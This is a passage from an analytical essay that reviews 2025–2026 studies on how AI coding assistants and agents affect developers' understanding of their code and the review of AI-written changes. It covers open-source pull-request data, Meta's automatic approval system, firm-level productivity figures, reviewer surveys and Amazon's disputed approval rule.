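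The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone in that group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The average may therefore understate how much time the assistant saved.

The quiz showed a clearer difference. The group with AI averaged about 50% and the group without it about 65%. The gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary gives the higher average as 67%, although its chart shows about 65%. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

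The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but they offer a plausible explanation for the pattern. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median participant with AI ran into one. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as starting an operation and never waiting for it. People who fixed these had to learn ideas that the quiz tested, so in effect they had to pass the control gate that Spinellis describes.

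The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
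| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the group without AI, and finished slightly sooner. The two highest scorers began much like the people who delegated everything, by letting the assistant write the code, but they then asked questions about it. People who copied out the AI's code by hand scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, which suggests that thinking about the code mattered more than typing it.

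These patterns are only suggestive. Most groups had four people or fewer, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who was curious, or already knew more about asynchronous programming, might both ask better questions and score higher. Anthropic says in its summary that this part of the analysis does not establish cause and effect.

The overall result is sounder, but it is narrow. The session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. Participants were learning a library they had no need to use again. An engineer who asks an agent to change a familiar system starts with much more knowledge and may miss out on less learning. The quiz also tested general knowledge of Trio, whereas a maintainer needs to understand a particular program. Shen and Tamkin didn't ask anyone to maintain the code afterwards.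 They expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less participation.

### How well people know the code that AI wrote for them

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents and asked participants about their own programs. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves.

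The students with the agent met more of the requirements and finished sooner. They then scored much lower on 12 surprise questions about their own code. They were worse at recognising names and passages from it, and at identifying what a given piece was for. Knowing a piece's purpose is certainly part of what Naur meant by a theory, though remembering its exact wording is not. The groups did not clearly differ on questions about what would happen if the code changed.

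In a final task, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games, with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others. The statistical analysis by Balepur and colleagues suggests that agent users started with better code but understood it less, and that these two effects cancelled out. Among students whose first versions were equally good, agent users tended to do worse. A company that looked only at how fast its developers delivered the next feature might not notice this loss of understanding.

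Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who let edits through by sending another request. The students who accepted edits file by file still scored below the chatbot group's average. This is weak evidence that reading an agent's code teaches less than writing one's own, because there were only seven of these students and they already had more background knowledge.

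Another experiment showed a smaller loss. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat. For a third piece, they only read the task description. The researchers then planted faults in all three pieces for them to find. Participants found 89% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 67% in code they had never seen.

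Working with AI therefore left people with a good part of an author's understanding. On these small tasks, it also cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15 and lengthened the later search for faults by only half a minute, although people still missed more faults. Those who relied most on generated code and copied their prompts from the task description did worse. The advantage of writing by hand came partly from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults they caught in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for AI-assisted code. Authors forget their code, so this part of the advantage should shrink over time.

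Results from smaller studies are mixed. According to Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and co-authors found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI among 21 participants, though those who let the AI direct the work struggled to explain what they had done or apply it elsewhere. Qiao and co-authors studied 15 people changing an existing codebase. GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding of the code, and those who checked its output often understood more.

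### Weeks and months later

The experiments lasted a few hours at most, while Storey's team took about half a semester to get stuck. A student project course in which AI agents wrote code from specifications provides better evidence on that timescale. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) tracked how well the students understood their code during the course. Those who used no AI understood it well throughout. The heaviest users understood very little around the ninth and tenth lectures, but comprehension then improved whatever the level of AI use. Some teams recovered after cutting back on AI, and others recovered while still using it heavily. The students were not randomly assigned to use more or less AI, so the early gap may partly reflect who chose to rely on it. The recovery still suggests that a team can regain its understanding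 without giving up AI.

Project records cover longer periods but provide less evidence about comprehension. *Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (2026) compared 260 student team projects from ten semesters, before and after AI tools became common. It found no support for the assumption that AI leads teams to submit their work in fewer, larger batches. This is mildly reassuring because smaller changes are easier to follow, but the researchers did not ask the students to explain their code.

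The main evidence that AI does not harm maintenance comes from *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial in which developers extended code that others had written with or without AI assistants. The trial found no reliable difference in how efficiently the new developers worked. Code originally written by habitual AI users scored slightly higher on a measure of quality after the new developers had changed it.

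This is good evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is inherently harder to maintain. But all the newcomers started without the original authors' understanding, whether or not those authors had used AI, so the trial is better evidence about technical debt than about cognitive debt. To measure cognitive debt, researchers would need to bring the original authors back to their own code after some months and test whether those who had used AI had lost the advantage that authors normally have over newcomers. The assistants in the trial also came from the first two generations, before agents routinely wrote whole features.

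Companies have longer records of real work, and some practitioners suggest checking them for signs of cognitive debt, such as slower recovery from failures or more failed changes. Tavantzis and colleagues quote one practitioner who says that a ten-minute fix can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. But recovery can also slow because the software has grown or experienced staff have left, and none of these figures measures understanding directly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same difficulty for skills in general. Controlled studies can observe people learning, but only on a small scale, while the vast records of how people use AI don't show what they learn.

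## Who reviews AI-written changes in open-source projects

Companies keep most of their code reviews private, but open-source projects work in public, and many accept changes from strangers. Many also use GitHub, a website that stores code and records who opened each pull request, who commented on it and whether a maintainer merged it. These records show who took part, but not what a reviewer learned.

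*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests had no review. A second comparison in the paper makes this figure much less alarming, although the figure alone might suggest that people have largely stopped reviewing AI's code.

### How the researchers identified AI-written changes

The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan built by searching GitHub for traces of five coding agents (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). Devin opens pull requests from its own account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor usually put their work on a branch (a separate line of development) whose name starts with the product's name. Claude Code adds a note naming Claude as a co-author.

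Duma and colleagues used the version that ends on 1 August 2025, which holds 932,791 pull requests, according to *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). The 33,596 pull requests are those from the 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which people on GitHub use to bookmark projects they like.

These search methods miss many AI-written changes, because a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot or deletes the co-author note leaves no trace. Some of the traces are also ambiguous. When Bodkin and colleagues checked pull requests they had detected only by branch name, they could confirm an agent's involvement for 95% of the Codex branches but only 49% of the Cursor ones. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that Codex accounts for 21,799 of the 33,596 AIDev pull requests and Claude Code for 459, so AIDev mostly describes how people handled Codex in its first few months.

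AIDev also includes human-written pull requests for comparison. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of these after finding that bots or AI agents had created them. They then separated comments by AI tools from comments by people, and used word patterns to sort the people's comments into three groups:

- Agent steering, in which a person gives an AI tool an order, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure".
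- Automation, in which a person sends a command to an ordinary tool, for instance to rerun the tests.
- Human review, which covers everything else.

The last group includes both detailed criticism of the code and comments like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), because the researchers couldn't reliably separate substantial comments from routine ones. They checked 800 comments by hand and agreed with the automatic sorting 96.5% of the time.

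### What the 61% includes

Of the 33,596 AI-written pull requests, 20,621 had no recorded review. Only AI tools commented on another 7,625, or 23%. People took part in the remaining 5,350, or 16%, often alongside an AI tool.

This does not mean that maintainers merged 84% of these changes unread, because the total includes pull requests that projects rejected or ignored. Duma and colleagues also count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer approved it without writing anything, and they point out that the maintainer may still have read it.

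The undercount may be larger than that. Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. Li and colleagues list 28,875 formal verdicts, such as approvals, and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code in separate tables. The matching totals suggest that Duma and colleagues left those tables out. If they did, some of the "unreviewed" changes had a formal approval or even detailed comments on the code.

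### The comparison within the same projects

A low review rate for AI-written changes means little unless we know how often the same projects review changes written by people. Duma and colleagues therefore looked at the projects for which they had both AI-written and human-written changes. The table gives shares of all pull requests in those projects, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Recorded review | 9,616 AI-written changes | 5,574 human-written changes |
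|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI tools | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviewing AI-written and human-written changes at almost the same rate (2,896 and 1,718 changes, respectively). AI-written changes were slightly more likely to receive some review.

The 61% depends heavily on which projects are in the data. Outside the comparison group, about 74% of AI-written changes had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only about 10%. AIDev's human-written changes come from projects with at least 500 stars, so the comparison leaves out many smaller projects. Some of these may have a single developer with nobody to ask for a review. Their human-written changes might go unreviewed as often as their AI-written ones, but AIDev doesn't include those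 human-written changes.

The larger difference was in what people wrote. On AI-written changes, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. People left 43 ordinary comments (those in the broad "human review" group) for every 100 AI-written changes and 74 for every 100 human-written ones.

Part of this difference comes from the sorting rules. A reviewer's request to fix a failing test counts as human review if it goes to a colleague, but as steering if it goes to Copilot. In either case, the reviewer may have read the code carefully or only glanced at a warning from continuous integration. The requests differ more in their effects, because a colleague who makes the fix may learn something from it.

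Other ways of counting give a less even result. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and co-authors, who also used AIDev projects with both agent-written and human-written changes. They found that people intervened in a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the human-written ones. The median pull request had no comments on particular lines, whether an agent or a person wrote it, so light review was evidently normal in these projects.

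### Reviews by the person who asked for the change

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also analyses GitHub records, which run into 2026. In mid-2025, over half of the merged AI-written changes in its sample had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. The median AI-written change took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. Human-written changes still took longer, about eight hours.

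Duma and colleagues' data stop in the middle of 2025, so they cover a period when many projects were still merging agents' work without checking it. The later trend is encouraging, though not all studies show it. The same paper cites Yu and co-authors, who followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time.

Much of the human review of AI-written changes also comes from the person who ran the agent. Averaged across projects, that person was the only human involved in 40.1% of merged AI-written changes, while the author was the only human in the discussion for 21.5% of human-written changes. Someone else took part in about a quarter of the AI-written changes and nearly half of the human-written ones.

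Whether AI-written or human-written changes get more independent review depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, a review by the person who ran it counts as independent, and about 65% of AI-written changes had an independent human reviewer, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person was reviewing their own work, and the figure for AI-written changes drops to 25%. Both views are defensible. Someone who asked for a retry loop and then read the result did examine code they hadn't written, but they reviewed it with the same assumptions they had when they made the request.

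Projects seem to be selective about which changes they review. Among those that merged some changes without review, 69% of AI-written changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. The researchers suggest that projects decide based on perceived risk. An unread test can contain the same mistake as the code, as the shop's tests did, but skipping its review may seem like a safe way to save time because customers never run tests.

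### Longer changes with fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues collected GitHub data to support their proposal for auditing whether AI developers understand their own work. The data covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents they could detect were in use.

Bodkin and colleagues counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks. This measure includes approvals without a comment and excludes rejected changes, so the rates are much higher than those in Duma and colleagues' study. In June 2026, people had reviewed 71% of merged changes with detectable AI involvement and 79% of the other merged changes. Those other changes certainly include some AI-written code. Only 17% of the pull requests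 submitted that quarter had a detectable trace of AI, and Bodkin and colleagues treat that figure as a minimum.

The gap between the two rates also depends on how projects are weighted. These percentages give the most weight to projects with the most changes. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted projects by their number of active core contributors, both rates were about 78%. The lower rate for AI-written changes therefore seems to come from projects that merge many changes for their number of people.

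Review was rarest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People had reviewed only about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024, and the rate fell from 43% in October 2025 to 20% in June 2026. Part of that drop comes from a shift in which projects the data include, because in projects active throughout the study, the recent rate was typically around 40% and showed no steady decline. The accounts' share of all merged changes grew from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. But Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the changes.

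Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI involvement, and to 46% for other changes. They think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

The ratio can also fall because changes get longer. Their tables allow a rough calculation for the changes that people reviewed:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
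|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Average comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

The third row is the second row divided by the first, with length measured in thousands of lines. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, while the average change with AI involvement was more than twice as long as a change in early 2024. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from longer changes.

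Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on a change of 366 lines and leaves one comment, then does the same for a change of 772 lines. The number of comments per thousand lines falls by more than half. The reviewer has spent as much time on the second change as on the first, but less than half as much on each line. At the preparation rate Fagan gave for inspecting systems software, one person would need about six hours for 772 lines.

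That comparison is somewhat unfair to today's reviewers. The line counts include deleted lines and automatically generated files, which a reviewer can often skip, and a few very large changes can raise the average. People might also comment less because an AI tool has already pointed out the small problems. Still, there is much more code to read, since the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as many lines per quarter in mid-2026 as in early 2024.

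### Changes that only an AI tool reviewed

Automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents, according to a finding by He and co-authors cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026).

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, a 2026 paper by Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues for the Mining Software Repositories conference, compared pull requests that only people had commented on with those that only AI tools had commented on. It used comments on particular lines in the AIDev dataset and considered pull requests that had received no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 68.4% of the 1,176 pull requests in the human-only group and 45.2% of the 281 in the AI-only group. They closed 22% of the human-only group without merging them, compared with 35% of the AI-only group.

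Chowdhury and colleagues then searched the comments on the 98 closed AI-only pull requests for words associated with serious problems, such as crashes, security flaws and poor performance. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained such a word. They conclude that AI reviewers produce too much noise to replace people, and that this noise contributes to projects abandoning changes.

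The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Merging isn't a measure of good review, since a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw should prevent a merge. Maintainers may also ignore changes they don't want, which would leave AI tools as the only reviewers of changes that were never likely to succeed. The researchers did not apply their noise measure to merged changes, so we can't tell whether the comments on those were better. The measure may also miss useful comments that contain none of its chosen words. The tool with the most closed pull requests was a security scanner, which does a narrower job than general review.

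Developers' responses give more direct evidence that AI comments were often unhelpful. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from various AI tools. These results mostly describe tools from 2025 or earlier, and current ones should find more real faults. Even with better models, projects still have a reason to involve a person, because someone on the project needs to know what changed.

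### Who bears the cost of review

An agent lets a stranger produce a large change in minutes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether it belongs in the project, whether it works and who will maintain it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) collects what open-source projects have written about this problem. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, complain about thousand-line AI-generated pull requests that add features nobody asked for. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, which checks code for common mistakes, don't want review to become "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance". The team behind the drawing tool tldraw temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders.

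*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports how review workload changed for the 239 practitioners whose views on trust and approval appear above. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78% had seen more changes needing review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI-generated changes from newcomers were a major problem for 26% and a minor one for another 35%.

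The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a change looks finished but its purpose, testing or ownership is unclear. One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague, AI-generated description, which 65% selected. A polished description used to suggest that the contributor understood the change, but an agent can now write one for a contributor who doesn't.

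Of the 128 reviewers who gave usable answers about how a contributor's effort affected them, 45% said they only audited changes with little visible human work and put less into teaching the contributor. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it weakens one of the main ways newcomers learn a project. When asked about suspected low-effort AI submissions from newcomers, 56% said they would first ask the contributor to demonstrate understanding, and only 13% said they would close changes that looked like unmodified AI output.

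The respondents have experience reviewing code, but not all of them maintain open-source projects. They described their own behaviour, and the questions sometimes mentioned "low-effort" AI contributions, which may have encouraged complaints. Some also said that good preparation mattered more to them than who or what wrote the code.

Project records support part of their account. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) counted pull requests that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning low-quality, low-value AI output. The number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. The labels are an imperfect measure of quality, since maintainers' reasons ranged from code that failed to build to a feeling that a change looked AI-generated. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites Afroz and co-authors, who studied 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate for one-time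 contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Other people's careless submissions may now be making it harder for newcomers to get good changes merged.

### What activity logs cannot show

GitHub's records can miss reviews that happen elsewhere. Developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, often from their own computers, and may read every line before opening a pull request. They may also discuss a change in a meeting or a private chat. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) studied changes that AI tools had both written and reviewed. It warns that people may also have reviewed these changes without appearing in the data.

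A maintainer's comments also don't show that they understood the code. A maintainer can write "lgtm" without reading a line, or tell an agent to fix a failing test without knowing why it failed. Bodkin and colleagues accept that falling review figures do not prove that understanding is poor, just as stable figures would not prove that it is good. Whether the same maintainer can later explain the code might be a better guide, but none of these studies tested this.

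The record of a review doesn't show the faults that the reviewer missed. Suppose the shop's retry loop had been a pull request to an open-source project. A maintainer reads it, misses the double charge, asks for longer waits between attempts, and approves the new version once the agent has made the change. Duma and colleagues would count a human reviewer, Bodkin and colleagues would count a formal review, and Chowdhury and colleagues would count any merge as a good outcome. The double charge would first come to light when a customer complained some weeks later, and researchers would have to trace the complaint to the pull request to learn that the review had failed.

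## Large companies where code outgrew review capacity

Companies can measure things that GitHub's public records don't show, such as how long a change waits for a reviewer and whether it later causes an outage. Meta has published some of these figures. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the changes people merged there contained 106% more significant lines of code than a year earlier. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and they attribute over 80% of that rise to coding agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code as the year before.

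The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting for a reviewer.

### Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes and merges them without waiting for a person. Many of these changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance such as deleting unused code. RACER works from prepared prompts called runbooks, and RADAR puts its changes through a series of checks:

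1. The runbook needs a good record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents (failures in the live service) and few reverts or rejections by reviewers.
2. Fixed rules exclude some code altogether, such as open-source code and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting.
3. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. A change from a trusted runbook must be among the safest 50%, and one from any other runbook among the safest 20%.
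4. A language model reads the change and must place every part of it in a category that Meta considers safe, such as added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or a security weakness sends the change to a person.

A change that passes merges after a set waiting period, during which a person can still reject it. The limit is stricter for changes that human developers submit, and by default only the safest 5% qualify. The author can merge a qualifying change at once and have a colleague read the code afterwards. If the change also meets further criteria, nobody has to read it.

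By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report a revert rate one third that of other changes and an incident rate one fiftieth as high. RADAR handles the changes that were least likely to fail, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In an example Adams and colleagues give, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes would include six of them and the other 900 would include four. The unflagged changes would then have about a fourteenth of the flagged group's incident rate, even if people reviewed both groups in the same way.

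The rates are also based on all the changes that RADAR reviewed, and it merged only 62% of those. If some of the rest were never merged, the rates per merged change are somewhat higher than the reported rates.

A footnote in the paper gives better evidence of what Meta lost by skipping human review. Experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. Their examination doesn't cover smaller faults, which developers may fix without declaring an incident. Meta later relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues describe safety as stable, but they don't publish separate rates from before and after.

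RADAR saves time on the changes it accepts. The median review time for these changes was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which can't be correct as written. Houck reads it as 3.3 times faster, or a cut of roughly 70%. Adams and colleagues don't report whether RADAR helped with the original problem by letting people get through the remaining changes sooner.

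The shop's retry loop would be a hard case for this system. Meta's safe categories include defensive programming, and its reviewing model looks for improvements to error handling. A loop that retries a failed payment looks like both. The risk model might well send the change to a person because it touches payments. If it didn't, the language model would have to identify the lost-reply problem without human help.

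Adams and colleagues acknowledge that automated review could reduce the spread of knowledge. They say a network analysis found that the trade-off is currently favourable, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they give no figures. The finding is plausible for deletions of unused code, which would teach a reviewer little. They warn that the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more kinds of change.

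### Where the gains from faster coding go

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Harvard economists Chen and Stratton looked for a review bottleneck across several hundred companies. They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records link code on GitHub to tasks in Jira, a project management program, so the economists could follow work from the first lines of code to release.

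Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms after they adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This method, called difference-in-differences, measures the effect of adoption only if all the firms would have changed in similar ways without it. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials delay adoption by different amounts at different firms. But some firms might hurry to adopt agents because they expect a busy year, which would make the agents look more productive than they are.

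The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, with data up to March. A November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August. The revised figures below come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
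| Completed tasks | Small rise, not statistically significant | +14%, borderline |

A task counts as complete once its code is in use, so these firms wrote much more code but released only a little more software. It isn't clear exactly how much of the gain they lost, because the August version ruled out a rise in completed tasks of more than 12% and the revised estimate is above that. The number of completed tasks could also understate the gain if tasks had grown, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of this when they used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer.

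Review seems to account for much of the difference. In the November revision, the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56%. Changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 59% longer. Longer waits alone would not reduce how much a company releases in a year, since the delayed changes still arrive. The more lasting effect is on engineers' time. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour going into coding fell by 23% while the labour going into review rose by 43%. In the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revision, so some of the additional code made more work for everyone involved.

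Companies can't easily fix the shortage of review capacity by hiring, because someone already familiar with the code carried out 83% of the reviews, and new employees take time to become familiar with it. AI review tools have not solved the problem so far either. Although 79% of the firms had adopted them, people still did most of the reviewing.

Woodruff had argued two days earlier that teams with too much code to read usually approve it without real scrutiny, but withdrew that claim after reading the revision. Comments per pull request rose by 39%, and bug reports per developer didn't clearly change. Lines of code grew only slightly more than pull requests, so longer changes can't explain many of the extra comments. Woodruff concludes that review is still working despite the heavy load.

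That is a reasonable reading, but the code may have drawn more comments because it had more faults, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers found a larger share of them. Woodruff also points out that companies which pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages. Comments per change fell in the public AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

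Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. In their model, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but a gap that large could put companies under strong pressure to shorten review. Woodruff notes that a company can speed up approvals by making changes easier to understand or by scrutinizing them less, and that its dashboards would look the same either way.

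### What reviewers say about keeping up

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people there who had recently commented on code. The researchers don't name the company, but three of the four work at Microsoft. They received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026, from about 9% of those they contacted. Each question went to only some respondents, and a few hundred answered each question about what had changed since AI-assisted coding began.

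Among these respondents, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Nearly all (93%) had reviewed changes that an AI review bot had commented on, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Most thought AI had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews.

Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, most likely because overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The result therefore doesn't show that AI review is useless, and a modest benefit would be hard to detect because so few people had never used it. It does suggest that reviewing the additional code has taken up whatever time AI review saves.

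The survey also asked whether particular problems had become more or less frequent since AI-assisted coding began.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

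Spinellis's argument would lead us to expect authors who can't explain their changes, since an author no longer has to understand code to get it working. About a quarter of respondents had this problem in at least half of their reviews. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and being told that the AI did it and they left it that way. Another used to review changes lightly when a colleague had a record of writing working code, but now reviews every change as closely as an intern's, because the colleague may not have written it.

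An interviewee also described a fault similar to the shop's double charge. An AI-written change fixed the reported problem but would also have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team realised this only after merging the change.

Descriptions of code changes improved, probably because agents write them readily. Respondents also said that authors ignored their comments less often than before, but interviewees complained that authors were ignoring them more. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads, some of whom work on old code that AI handles badly, may see more of the problems.

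Respondents most often said that having authors review their own changes before submitting them helped most, followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent. Self-review could once again give each change an author who understands it, if authors actually read the code. But they could follow the same rule without understanding the change by sending the code to an AI reviewer and accepting its corrections. These findings are respondents' opinions, and the researchers did not measure whether reviews improved.

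### Confidence in understanding AI-written code

LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, asked about understanding more directly in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*).

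Even so, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Knowing the intent may be enough for many changes, but it would not have been enough for the retry loop, whose intent was clear.

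The survey measured confidence rather than comprehension, and the 26% includes only people who gave the most confident answer. Those who were fairly confident may understand the code well enough to maintain it. CodeRabbit, the survey's sponsor, also benefits if companies believe their engineers can't keep up. Harjot Gill, its chief executive, says CodeRabbit itself releases most of its low-risk changes without human review and tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves.

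Respondents also considered a case in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent would hold the person who requested the change accountable for how the code behaves, though that person may have done nothing beyond writing the request.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), in *Fortune*, cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the failures. It also cites a CNBC report on a note to staff from Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's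 infrastructure, who wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the site.

Press reports also described a new rule that would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The story spread widely. Rogelberg (2026), also in *Fortune*, reported that Elon Musk responded to it by advising caution.

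Amazon said in a statement on its website that the reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting one person's error spread so far. It also said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its original claims and that the meeting was a routine weekly one.

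It would therefore be wrong to say that Amazon established such a rule after AI-written code took down its site. Treadwell's note and the denial may be compatible, because Amazon could have added checks for all changes to critical systems, whether or not an engineer used AI. If the report is right, the deleted reference shows that somebody at Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, but a draft is weak evidence that they were a cause.

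Some companies may well require senior approval for all AI-generated code. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company introduced this rule after AI-generated code caused outages. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed company, with no figures on whether outages then became rarer.

In the one incident that Amazon accepts as AI-related, the engineer followed wrong advice about a system because they didn't know enough to see the error. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied. A senior colleague might have noticed that the wiki was out of date, but only if they knew that particular system, which not every senior engineer does. A rule about AI-written code would also send more work to experienced people who know the code, and Chen and Stratton's results suggest that their time is already what limits review.

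### Houck and Laycock on where people learn a system

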